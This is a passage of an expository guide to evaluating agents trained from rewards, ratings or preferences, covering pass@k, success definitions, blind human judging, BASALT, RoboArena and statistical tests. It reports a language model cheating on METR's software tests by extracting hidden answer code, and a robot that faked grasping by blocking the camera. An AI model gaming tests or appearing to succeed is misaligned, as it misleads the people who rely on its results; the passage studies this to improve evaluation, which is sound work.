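When attempts start from different positions, the formula for k tries needs a correction. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, applied pass@k to robots that start from varied positions. If q(c) is the chance of success from starting position c, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_c\left[1-(1-q(c))^k\right]$$

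where the expectation is the average over starting positions. Imagine one robot that succeeds half the time from every position, and another that always succeeds from half of the positions and never from the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten tries from each position, the first robot reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%, because trying again doesn't help from a position where it always fails.

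Real agents fall between these extremes. One of Sun and colleagues' agents succeeded in 37.1% of single attempts at a simulated threading task. Given 32 tries from each starting position, it succeeded at least once from 88.6% of the positions. If every position had been equally hard, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once from any given position. An experimenter therefore can't reliably convert a success rate into a best-of-k score, or the reverse, without results for each starting position.

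Sun and colleagues also found that pass@k often peaked earlier in training than pass@1. Later checkpoints became more reliable from easy positions but lost their occasional successes from hard ones. Losing these successes mattered for further training. The researchers took an early and a late checkpoint with similar pass@1, collected each one's successful attempts, and trained a new agent on each set combined with the original data. The agent trained with the early checkpoint's successes reached a pass@1 of 37.1% on the threading task, and the other reached 32.1%. On a task of putting away a mug, the figures were 55.8% and 50.2%.

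A high pass@k can therefore be a good sign if a team plans to train the agent further. Sun and colleagues use it only to study training in a simulator, where a program can return the robot to the same starting position, and they don't suggest that a robot in use should get 32 tries.

### When a maximum is a fair measure

A maximum is a fair measure if the user will get k tries and can recognise the best one. A programmer who asks a language model for ten programs can run each against a set of tests and keep one that passes, but a robot that drops a plate can't try again with the same plate. If recognising the best result takes human judgement, as it does with backflips, someone has to watch all the candidates, and that time should be counted as part of the human time the method requires.

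Experimenters can also use a maximum to find a good agent, as long as they measure how good it is with fresh trials. If 20 checkpoints all succeed half the time and each is tested with 100 attempts, the best will score about 59% on average. Another 100 attempts with that checkpoint will average 50%, because the luck behind its high score doesn't carry over. If one checkpoint really is better than the others, it will keep most of its lead in the retest.

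*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains language-model agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a version of this. For the new method and each method it is compared with, the paper selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on a set of validation tasks and runs only that checkpoint on the final benchmark. A competing method that gets worse late in training can therefore still be scored on an earlier, better checkpoint.

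The retest should cover whatever the experimenter selected. New attempts with the same agent correct for luck in testing, but not for luck in training. To show that a reward formula is good, the experimenter has to train new agents on it, as Ma and colleagues did. The winner of a user study has to be retested with new people if the claim is that people can teach a task with ratings.

In a comparison of hand-coded rewards, ratings and preferences, each arm should also choose its best checkpoint using only information that a real project would have. If the true score picks the checkpoint for all three, the arms based on human labels get information they would otherwise lack. Instead, raters could rate some clips from each checkpoint, and the people who give preferences could compare clips from different checkpoints. The hand-coded arm can use its own reward, since a programmer would have it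 in practice.

### What counts as a success

A success rate avoids some of the trouble with returns. It doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, and people outside the field can understand it. But somebody has to write the definition, and the details can decide the result. In the example with agents A, B and C, the threshold was 60. Other thresholds give other winners:

| Return needed for success | A | B | C |
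|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 70 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

An experimenter who chooses the threshold after seeing the returns can make any of the three agents win. The experimenter should therefore base the threshold on the task and write it down before training starts. A task like Half Cheetah has no natural threshold, because no particular speed makes a run a success, so the mean return is probably the better measure there. Even natural thresholds can be harsh. On the cabinet task that Yu and colleagues used, the robot succeeds if it moves the door past 0.39, so a door at 0.38 counts the same as one the robot never touched.

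All-or-nothing scoring also loses information about near misses. In Zhang and colleagues' dishwasher task, the robot has to push in both trays and close the door. A robot that always pushes in the trays but never closes the door has a success rate of 0%, the same as one that walks in the wrong direction. (On a reaching task, one of the methods they tested walked in the wrong direction in all 20 of the attempts they examined.) On a hard task, every method may score close to zero, so the success rate can't distinguish them.

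Partial credit can help, for example by giving a third of a point for each tray and for the door. A robot that never closes the door would then score 67%. A robot that does the whole job in half its attempts and nothing in the others would score 50%, although it is the only one of the two that ever finishes. Partial credit also has the same problem as hand-coded rewards, because someone has to decide what each step is worth. Reporting the success rate for each step, next to the rate for the whole task, avoids choosing weights.

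The success rate also depends on when success is checked. If a block only has to be on top of the stack at some moment, a block that slides across the top and falls off will count. Zhang and colleagues require the robot to let go and the stack to stay in place for one second. Counting success at any moment takes the maximum over all steps of an attempt, so it never gives a lower rate than counting success at the end. For a backflip, the experimenter has to decide whether the agent succeeds when it has turned over, when it lands upright or when it is still standing a second later.

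A longer time limit can raise an agent's success rate by allowing more tries within each attempt, which the success rate doesn't show. A robot arm with a 30% chance of picking up an object on each grasp will succeed in about 66% of attempts if it has time for three grasps, but in only 30% if it has time for one. Two studies that use the same task with different time limits can therefore report very different success rates for equally good agents.

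The definition also has to cover agents that reach the goal by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into this in June 2026 with OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such attempts:

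| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. The way cheating is counted also changes how Sol ranks against other models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, which puts Sol either below it or far above it. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, so estimates in that range would be unreliable even without cheating.

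Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all of METR's data for several of the most informative long tasks. It can also overstate the success rate of an agent that cheats mainly when it is about to fail. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts, of which four succeed properly, three succeed by cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if the experimenter drops the cheating attempts. If the robot would have failed those three attempts without cheating, its success rate for honest work is 40%, so 57% is too high.

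Most comparisons of training signals should count attempts that involve cheating as failures and report their number separately. This number matters because an agent that often cheats may have learned from a reward that encourages it. The experimenter should list forbidden behaviour before training and give every arm the same instructions. METR believes that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so different wording alone could make success rates differ between arms.

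## Judging the finished agents by human viewers

A program can check whether a plate stands in a rack, but nobody has a trusted program for deciding whether a backflip is elegant or a new house matches the rest of its village. For tasks like these, experimenters have to ask people to watch and judge the finished agents. If they had such a program, they could use it as the reward and would have little need for ratings or preferences.

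Having people judge the agents avoids scoring them all with a reward that only some of them were trained on. But the result can still favour one training method if the judges know which agent made each video, see only the best moments of that method's agents, or answer a question that suits the way those agents learned.

### A fair procedure

The experimenter should run every finished agent in fresh episodes, using the same starting positions for all arms so that no agent gets an easier test. No arm should have used these positions for training or for choosing checkpoints. A random number generator should then choose the videos, so that nobody picks only the best ones, as White and colleagues did with the backflips. Whole episodes are safer than short clips, because an agent that lands a flip may fall three seconds later.

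Judges should not know which arm produced a video. A different camera angle or frame rate can identify an arm even when its name is hidden. In side-by-side comparisons, each arm should appear equally often on the left and right, in case judges favour one side.

The judges should also be people who didn't train any of the agents. Someone who has spent half an hour rewarding a particular way of running may recognise and prefer it. The inventors of a method are poor judges for similar reasons.

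Every judge needs the same written definition of the task. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in the video game Minecraft where, for example, agents had to build an animal pen in a village. The pen needed a gate and at least two animals of the same kind, and the agent was not allowed to harm the village. The instructions listed examples of harm, such as taking animals from existing pens or attacking villagers. Without that list, one judge might fail an agent for something that another ignores.

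Finally, several judges should watch some of the same videos, so that the experimenter can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can mislead. Two judges who each call 90% of attempts failures will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of videos on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If these two judges agree on 91% of videos, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low kappa can mean that the definition is vague, that the agents are hard to tell apart, or that people want different things. Asking judges to explain some of their answers helps find out which.

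### Success, rating or side-by-side choice

Judges can mark each attempt as a success or a failure, rate it on a scale, or choose the better of two attempts. A success count is easy to interpret but leaves out anything not covered by the definition of success. Ratings can record partial success and quality, though judges may use the scale differently or give most attempts a high score. Choosing between two attempts can reveal small differences but doesn't show whether either attempt is good.

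The judging format can determine which agent ranks first. Suppose an agent trained on ratings does low backflips and lands 90% of them, while an agent trained on preferences jumps much higher but lands only 70%. Judges who count clean landings will rank the rating-trained agent first. Judges who see the two flips side by side may mainly notice the difference in height and choose the preference-trained agent. The people who trained that agent also compared clips in pairs, and may have chosen high flips for the same reason. Side-by-side judging would then favour it by drawing attention to the quality its training emphasised.

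### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested this with language models. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the quality of 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model, including their accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the answers in pairs, with ties allowed. Four people judged each answer or pair. The researchers combined the judgements of three of them and converted the ratings into choices, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

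| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer better | Comparison: second answer better |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings: tie** | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| **Ratings: first answer better** | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| **Ratings: second answer better** | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 40.6% of pairs. By chance they would have agreed on about 33%, so kappa is only 0.11. Most of the mismatches were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The two formats had opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, about a third of the pairs for which both had a winner.

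Some of this disagreement would have occurred even if the format had been the same, because different people used the two formats. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. If we score the table the same way, agreement between the formats is 63.1%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the combined judgement of three people is less erratic than one person's. Two groups using the same format might therefore have agreed more often. A cleaner test would have two separate groups use each format.

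The language model GPT-3.5 provides a partial check because it gave both ratings and comparisons. These disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs, which differences between people can't explain. But the model picked opposite winners for only 8.9% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues showed it every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which probably produced many of the disagreements. In a smaller test, GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50% of pairs.

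The judges' explanations suggest that the format changed what they paid attention to. In one pair, the people comparing answers chose the denser one because the other seemed dull, while the people rating answers marked it down for being dense and not following the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects which training method wins. They had GPT-3.5 produce 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons of Alpaca's answers, and fitted a separate reward model to each set. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate, in percentage points, compared with picking one of Alpaca's answers at random.

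| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Training on comparisons was 5.9 points ahead of training on ratings when people compared answers side by side, but 0.7 points behind when they rated answers. With 553 instructions, a gap of 0.7 could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the lead disappeared than that it reversed. The gain from training on ratings hardly changed between the two tests, whereas both gains should have shrunk if ratings were simply a less sensitive test.

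All the training labels came from GPT-3.5, so the judges can't have been favoring agents that had learned their personal taste. Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The pattern also appeared when they converted the ratings into comparisons before training, so having a different loss for each kind of label is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

These experiments used short texts from older models, and the effect could be larger or smaller for videos of a running robot. But the risk is serious enough that a comparison of ratings and preferences should not rely on side-by-side judging alone. A success count might also favour the rating arm in White and colleagues' user study, because participants rated clips on a two-class scale, which is very close to marking successes and failures.

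The experimenter can collect judgements in all three formats from separate groups of judges. If the same arm wins in every format, it hardly matters whether the judging format matches the training format. If the preference arm wins only in side-by-side comparisons, the experimenter should report that result instead of averaging the formats into one score.

### A competition without a reward function

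BASALT, a Minecraft competition, relied entirely on human judges for its main ranking. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes its design. Teams built agents for four tasks: finding a cave, making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it, penning animals, and building a house in the style of a village. They received written descriptions of the tasks and recordings of people doing them, but no reward function.

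The organisers chose Minecraft because standard test tasks can reveal the goal without any human feedback. They cite an experiment on one such task, Hopper, in which an agent received the same reward at every step and still reached about a third of an expert's score, because staying upright earns points. In Minecraft, surviving doesn't lead an agent to build a house. The organisers also avoided tasks that a program could score, since teams could have used the program as a reward.

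The organisers ran the agents in new Minecraft worlds and recorded videos. A judge read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task in the same world, and chose the one that did better. The organisers estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission. They expected repeating the process to give similar but not identical scores. They also planned to ask judges about specific features of each performance, because an overall choice doesn't show why an agent lost.

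*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks in the first competition. KAIROS won with a score of 0.67, followed by obsidian with 0.61 and NotYourRL with 0.55. The organisers' baseline, which imitated the human recordings, scored −0.21. The organisers thought that a second round of judging might change the order of the top three. Their public leaderboard during the competition had so few judgements that its ranking was completely different from the final one.

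For the 2022 competition, the organisers used Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge. Each worker had to give a written reason for every choice, which Milani and colleagues found very helpful for spotting careless work. They removed 417 answers and kept 3,049 from 65 people. Judges called a draw in 28% to 44% of comparisons, depending on the task, compared with 80% the year before. The agents had improved, but the change of judges may also have contributed to the drop.

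The organisers also entered recordings of two human experts and an agent that acted at random. The table compares them with the top two teams and the baseline.

| | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
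| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The winners of both competitions combined machine learning with hand-written code. GoUp, for example, trained programs to recognise caves and animals but wrote a fixed series of actions for building a house. Two teams that worked on learning from preferences in 2022, KAIROS and KABasalt, scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the baseline. These scores are weak evidence against preferences as a training signal, because the teams also differed in their algorithms, programming effort and experience.

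In 2021, NotYourRL's reward model predicted the preferred clip with more than 80% accuracy on every task, but training on that reward didn't visibly improve the agents, so the team left it out of its submission. The team had generated the preferences with simple rules, such as always preferring a human's clip to an agent's, and a program can follow such rules without learning much about waterfalls or houses.

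*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) turned the tasks into a permanent benchmark and published the 2022 judgements, including answers to more specific questions. GoUp's agent made waterfalls at a rate much closer to that of the human players, but it was worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture, so counting waterfalls would have missed most of the difference between the agent and the players.

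Researchers can also use the specific questions to check the judges. Milani and colleagues advise looking at the answers about the random agent, which should do badly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. If judges say it chose a beautiful location, they may not have watched carefully.

### From pairwise judgements to a skill score

The BASALT scores come from TrueSkill, a system designed to rank players of video games. It gives each agent an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. If we ignore draws, the predicted chance that agent A beats agent B is

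$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\beta^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where β measures how much an agent's performance varies between attempts, and Φ converts the result into a probability using a bell curve. Suppose A has an estimated skill of 27, B has 25, and β is 4. If both uncertainties are 1, A has a 63% chance of winning. If both are 8, its chance falls to 56%, because the program knows less about either agent.

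After each judgement, TrueSkill raises its estimate of the winner's skill and lowers its estimate of the loser's. The change is larger if the result was surprising or the estimates were uncertain. The Bradley-Terry model can also rank agents from such judgements. Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo, the system used to rate chess players, partly because TrueSkill gives the uncertainty of each score.

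The prediction depends only on the difference between the two skill estimates, so the scores show relative standing, not competence. For example, three agents might all fail to find a cave, with one walking towards the hills, one wandering in circles and one standing still. Judges might choose the first over the second, and the second over the third, 80% of the time. Three other agents might always find a cave but take different amounts of time. If judges preferred the faster ones just as often, both groups would get the same skill scores.

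This happened in a milder form in the first BASALT competition. The obsidian team had the highest score for finding caves, 1.07, but even the best agents found them far less often than people do, according to Shah and colleagues' retrospective. The score also depends on who else is in the group, so GoUp's 0.73 in 2022 doesn't mean it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67 in 2021, especially since the 2022 group included human experts.

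Including human players and a random agent gives the scale familiar reference points. The table for 2022 shows that GoUp did much better than the random agent and clearly worse than an expert. But it doesn't show how many caves GoUp found, so judges also need to answer a direct question about success.

Combining tasks into one score brings another choice. The BASALT organisers adjusted each task's scores before averaging them:

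$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - m}{\max(s, 1)}$$

Here x is an agent's TrueSkill estimate, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the estimates for all agents on that task. Dividing by at least 1 prevents tiny differences from looking large when all the agents behave alike. Even so, KAIROS won in 2021 almost entirely because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. Its other scores were −0.23, 0.15 and −0.06. If the organisers had used each team's median score, obsidian would have won easily and KAIROS would have been about level with the fourth-placed team.

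An experimenter comparing three arms on one task can report the win rate and draws for each of the three pairings, with no need for a skill score. This also shows circular results that a single score would hide, such as ratings beating preferences, preferences beating the hand-coded reward, and the hand-coded reward beating ratings.

### Blind comparisons of real robots

Researchers have since used blind comparisons for robots that can attempt many different tasks. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised these comparisons at seven institutions with the same type of robot arm. For each comparison, a server selects two of seven policies at random. The evaluator chooses a task, arranges the objects and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, chooses the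 better one and explains why.

RoboArena's progress score gives partial credit instead of only counting successes. Atreya and colleagues calculate one ranking from the progress scores and another from the preferences, and recommend reporting both. Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. But the same person gives the scores and the preference, so one may influence the other. Separate judges would make the two measures more independent.

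To test these rankings, evaluators also ran the other five policies after each of the 612 comparisons, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The average progress over all the attempts served as the reference. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons matched it better than those from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. The reference was based on progress scores, which gave them an advantage, but preferences combined with a model of task difficulty matched it most closely.

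Under that model, A beats B roughly when A manages the task and B doesn't. If A manages a task 60% of the time and B manages it 40% of the time, A wins 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of comparisons and B wins 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. On a much harder task, with chances of 6% and 4%, the figures fall to about 6% and 4%. Comparisons therefore reveal little about which agent is better when a task is nearly impossible for both or too easy.

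Letting evaluators choose their own tasks is useful for testing general-purpose robots, but Atreya and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. An experimenter comparing training signals should use the same blinding and separate measures, but keep the task and starting positions fixed.

### Can an agent exploit its judges?

Agents sometimes earn a high reward by exploiting a glitch instead of doing the task. After the BASALT organisers announced their benchmark, a reader asked whether this would be a problem there too. One of the organisers replied that methods that learn from human feedback usually don't discover such glitches, because people don't give feedback that pushes an agent towards them. The organiser also argued that judges would catch an agent that avoided the task. For example, someone judging whether a robot moves quickly to the right will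 give a very low score to one that stands still.

Human viewers can judge failures that they can see, but they can miss behaviour that only looks right. OpenAI's 2017 post about the backflip describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People had rewarded what they saw, and new judges watching from the same camera could easily make the same mistake.

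Shah and colleagues acknowledge that judges may overlook something important or give too much weight to something trivial. They did not consider this a major problem for the competition, since the teams' aim was to satisfy the judges, but they add that in real applications it would be important to check that the judgements reflect real value. A comparison of training signals also needs this check. Agents trained on ratings or preferences, unlike the agent trained on the hand-coded reward, have learned from human impressions. If the raters and judges share a blind spot, these agents may get higher scores than they deserve.

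Atreya and colleagues raise a similar concern about RoboArena. They think robots are currently too limited for developers to tune them heavily to the judges' tastes, but they note that such tuning has already affected crowd-sourced rankings in other fields. They also haven't tested what happens when an evaluator deliberately gives misleading answers.

An experimenter can make exploitation harder by showing judges a camera angle not used in training. In a simulator, a program can also check facts that people can't see, such as whether the hand touches the object, even if it can't judge the whole task. If the human judges prefer an agent that fails that check, the experimenter should report both results and look at the videos again.

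## Sample sizes and a worked design for a three-way comparison

Whether a program or human judges score the finished agents, the result depends partly on luck in who gives the labels, which clips they see, the training run, the checkpoint and the test episodes.

### Why more test episodes are not enough

Suppose P people each provide one set of labels, the experimenter trains R agents on each set, and each agent attempts the task in E episodes. The typical error of the average success rate, called the standard error, is

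$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{PR} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{PRE}}$$

where $\sigma_P$ measures the variation between people and their label sets, $\sigma_R$ the variation between runs and $\sigma_E$ the variation between episodes. More episodes shrink only the last term, while more people shrink all three.

If a method's average success rate is 50%, and its true success rate has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people and 20 between runs, then $\sigma_E$ is about 43 points.

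| People | Runs per person | Episodes per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 100 | 9.6 points |
| 7 | 1 | 10,000 | 9.5 points |
| 7 | 5 | 100 | 6.6 points |
| 28 | 1 | 25 | 5.0 points |

Using a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the error. The last row uses the same 700 episodes as the first but spreads them over four times as many people, which almost halves the error.

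The same formula shows the problem with training ten seeds on one crowd's labels, as Metcalf and colleagues did. With 100 episodes per agent, the spread between the ten runs would suggest a standard error of about 6 points. If the standard deviation between crowds were 15 points, the standard error for a claim about people in general would be about 16. Crowds of 50 probably differ less than individuals do, but an experimenter with one crowd can't measure how much less.

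Checkpoints cause a similar confusion. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested two checkpoints of a robot that folds towels. The earlier one succeeded in 56% of 50 attempts and the later one in 92%. This is good evidence that the later checkpoint is better, but much weaker evidence about how much extra training would help in another run, because both checkpoints came from the same run. The 50 attempts also used only five starting positions, ten times each, so they are weaker evidence about new positions than attempts from 50 different positions would be.

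*ZERITH V2.5* (2026), a report on a robot policy, uses 2,000 or 10,030 episodes in its main controlled tests, but several of its comparisons average only three training seeds. The report gives the spread of the differences between seeds and notes that this is not the uncertainty in one model's success rate. With that many episodes, chance has little effect on the test results, and the main weakness is having only three seeds.

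### What ten attempts or seven people can show

Suppose one agent succeeds in seven of ten attempts and another in four of ten. If we shuffled the 20 results, 11 of them successes, and gave ten to each agent, one agent would get at least seven successes about 37% of the time. This is the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, the chance of a gap at least this large if the agents were equally good. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points, so the first agent could be far better or slightly worse.

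An experimenter can also work out in advance what a test could detect. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) does this by multiplying the standard error of the difference by a constant:

$$\delta_{\min} = (z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta}) \times \text{SE}$$

Here α is the false-positive rate and 1 − β is the chance of detecting a real difference. When these are 5% and 80%, the constant is about 2.8. The table uses this constant for two agents that each succeed about half the time.

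| Attempts per agent | Smallest difference that a test would usually detect |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 400 | 10 points |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many attempts. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports that telling success rates of 60% and 70% apart takes about 356 independent attempts per agent. *PhAIL* (2026), a benchmark on a real robot, reports that 10 to 20 attempts are usual in its field. Another survey, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), quotes a warning that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

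These calculations compare two finished agents. A comparison of two ways of teaching should use the number of people teaching as its sample size. Suppose six of the seven people who taught Cheetah in White and colleagues' user study had done better with ratings. If the methods were equally good, each person would have an even chance of doing better with ratings, and the probability of at least six doing so would be 8/128. Doubling this to include equally extreme results in the other direction gives a two-sided p-value of 0.125.

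With seven people, this sign test gives p < 0.05 only if the result is unanimous. Even if 80% of people in general did better with ratings, all seven would do so only 21% of the time. With 20 people, it would be enough for 15 to do better with ratings, and under the same assumption at least 15 would do so about 80% of the time.

The sign test ignores the size of the differences. Suppose the seven people did better with ratings by 20, 15, 12, 9, 8, 5 and −2 points. A permutation test tries every combination of plus and minus signs for these numbers, 128 in all. Four give a total at least as far from zero as the real one, so the p-value is 4/128, or 0.03. Six of the seven people did better with ratings in both examples, but here the exception was tiny. The experimenter has to choose the test before seeing the data, because picking whichever gives the lower p-value makes false positives more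 likely.

### Intervals and profiles for a handful of runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, showed how unreliable results from a few runs can be. They trained five algorithms on 26 Atari games, with 100 runs each, and repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a smaller study would have found. Researchers in this area usually compared median scores across games using three or five runs, but a reliable median took about 50 to 100. The algorithm DER may have been better than OTR, although the published scores ranked OTR higher.

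"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean as a steadier summary. It drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. For eight runs with returns of −12, 20, 25, 26, 33, 36, 38 and 42, the mean is 26 and the interquartile mean is (25 + 26 + 33 + 36)/4 = 30. One very bad run hardly changes the interquartile mean, which also uses more of the data than the median does.

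The interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs, so it can hide failures that the experimenter needs to know about. A method that fails in one run in five could have the same interquartile mean as one that never fails. It is also a poor summary of individual successes and failures, since with a success rate above 75% the middle half contains only successes, so the plain success rate is better for a backflip.

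Agarwal and colleagues use the bootstrap to show the uncertainty. If there are eight runs, a program draws eight at random from them, allowing repeats, and calculates the summary. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With several tasks, the program resamples the runs separately for each task. In their tests, the intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. They are also less useful for a single task with few runs, because the method assumes the observed runs are representative of all possible runs.

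In a user study, the program should draw people instead of runs and keep all of a person's agents together. Otherwise, three agents trained on one person's labels count as three independent results. The interval should be for the difference between methods, because two methods' separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear.

A performance profile shows the share of runs above each possible score. In the example, seven of the eight runs score above 0, four above 30 and one above 40. If one method's curve is above another's everywhere, that method is better whichever threshold is used. If the curves cross, one method may have fewer failures while the other produces more excellent agents.

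Agarwal and colleagues also estimate how likely a run of one method is to beat a run of another on a randomly chosen task. For several claimed improvements on Procgen, a set of 16 games, this probability was only 50% to 70%. They advise against sorting results into "significant" and "not significant", partly because a lack of significance doesn't show that two methods are equal. An experimenter who reports a p-value should therefore also give the size of the difference and its interval.

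### Deciding when to stop

Someone with an unclear result after ten attempts will be tempted to run ten more and test again. Each new test adds another chance of a false positive, so the overall false positive rate rises above 5%. Snyder and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that repeated Barnard's test, a common test for comparing two success rates, as results came in.

Snyder and colleagues' own method, STEP, allows repeated checks during testing. The experimenter sets a maximum number of attempts and a total false-positive rate. Before testing starts, the program spreads that rate evenly over the possible stopping points and works out which combinations of successes are lopsided enough to stop at each one. On the towel task, STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 attempts per checkpoint, depending on the maximum, instead of 50. After 100 attempts each, Snyder and colleagues could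 not separate success rates of 59% and 68%, or 68% and 76%, and they estimate that such differences would need a limit of about 500 attempts.

STEP handles only success and failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended the idea to any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a task that a robot completes. Their method, N-SCORE, starts with an evidence score X of 1 and updates it after each pair of attempts:

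$$X_{n+1} = \left(1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)\right) X_n$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. The program can change ξ as it learns, but only before it sees the next pair. With ξ at 0.5, a success by the new policy against a failure by the old one multiplies X by 1.5, and the reverse halves it. The experimenter stops and declares the new policy better when X reaches 20, which would take eight straight wins.

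If the new policy isn't better, X doesn't grow on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts such a game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the experimenter can check after every pair and still keep the false-positive rate to at most 5%.

Finer scores can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In one simulated task from a study of large robot models, N-SCORE needed 10 attempts per policy using partial credit, while STEP needed 40 using only success or failure. For a physical robot cutting an apple, 29 attempts were enough with partial credit, but 50 were inconclusive when scored only as success or failure.

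N-SCORE also works with returns if the experimenter can bound them. On HalfCheetah, Snyder and colleagues could distinguish agents trained with two common algorithms after running each agent for eight episodes. As with the towel checkpoints, this result applies only to the agents tested.

### Comparing three arms

Three arms give three pairs to compare. If each test has a 5% false-positive rate and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance to at most 5% by requiring each p-value to be below 0.05/3, or about 0.017. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.017, the next with 0.025 and the last with 0.05, and stops at the first that is too large. P-values of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.04 would all pass under Holm, but only the first would pass under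 Bonferroni.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with sequential testing. Once it has settled one pair, it passes that pair's share of the allowed error to the other pairs, and it assigns more attempts to policies that are hard to separate. On robot data, this took up to 50% fewer attempts than a sequential test with Bonferroni's correction. AnyRank leaves policies tied when there is not enough evidence to separate them.

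Bradley-Terry rankings order every pair of policies, even when the data can't separate them, so the order can be wrong. With 1,200 RoboArena evaluations of four policies, the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry ranking put PG-Diff above π0-FAST. AnyRank could not separate the two using the same evaluations, and with all the data it put π0-FAST ahead at 90% confidence.

### A backflip study from start to finish

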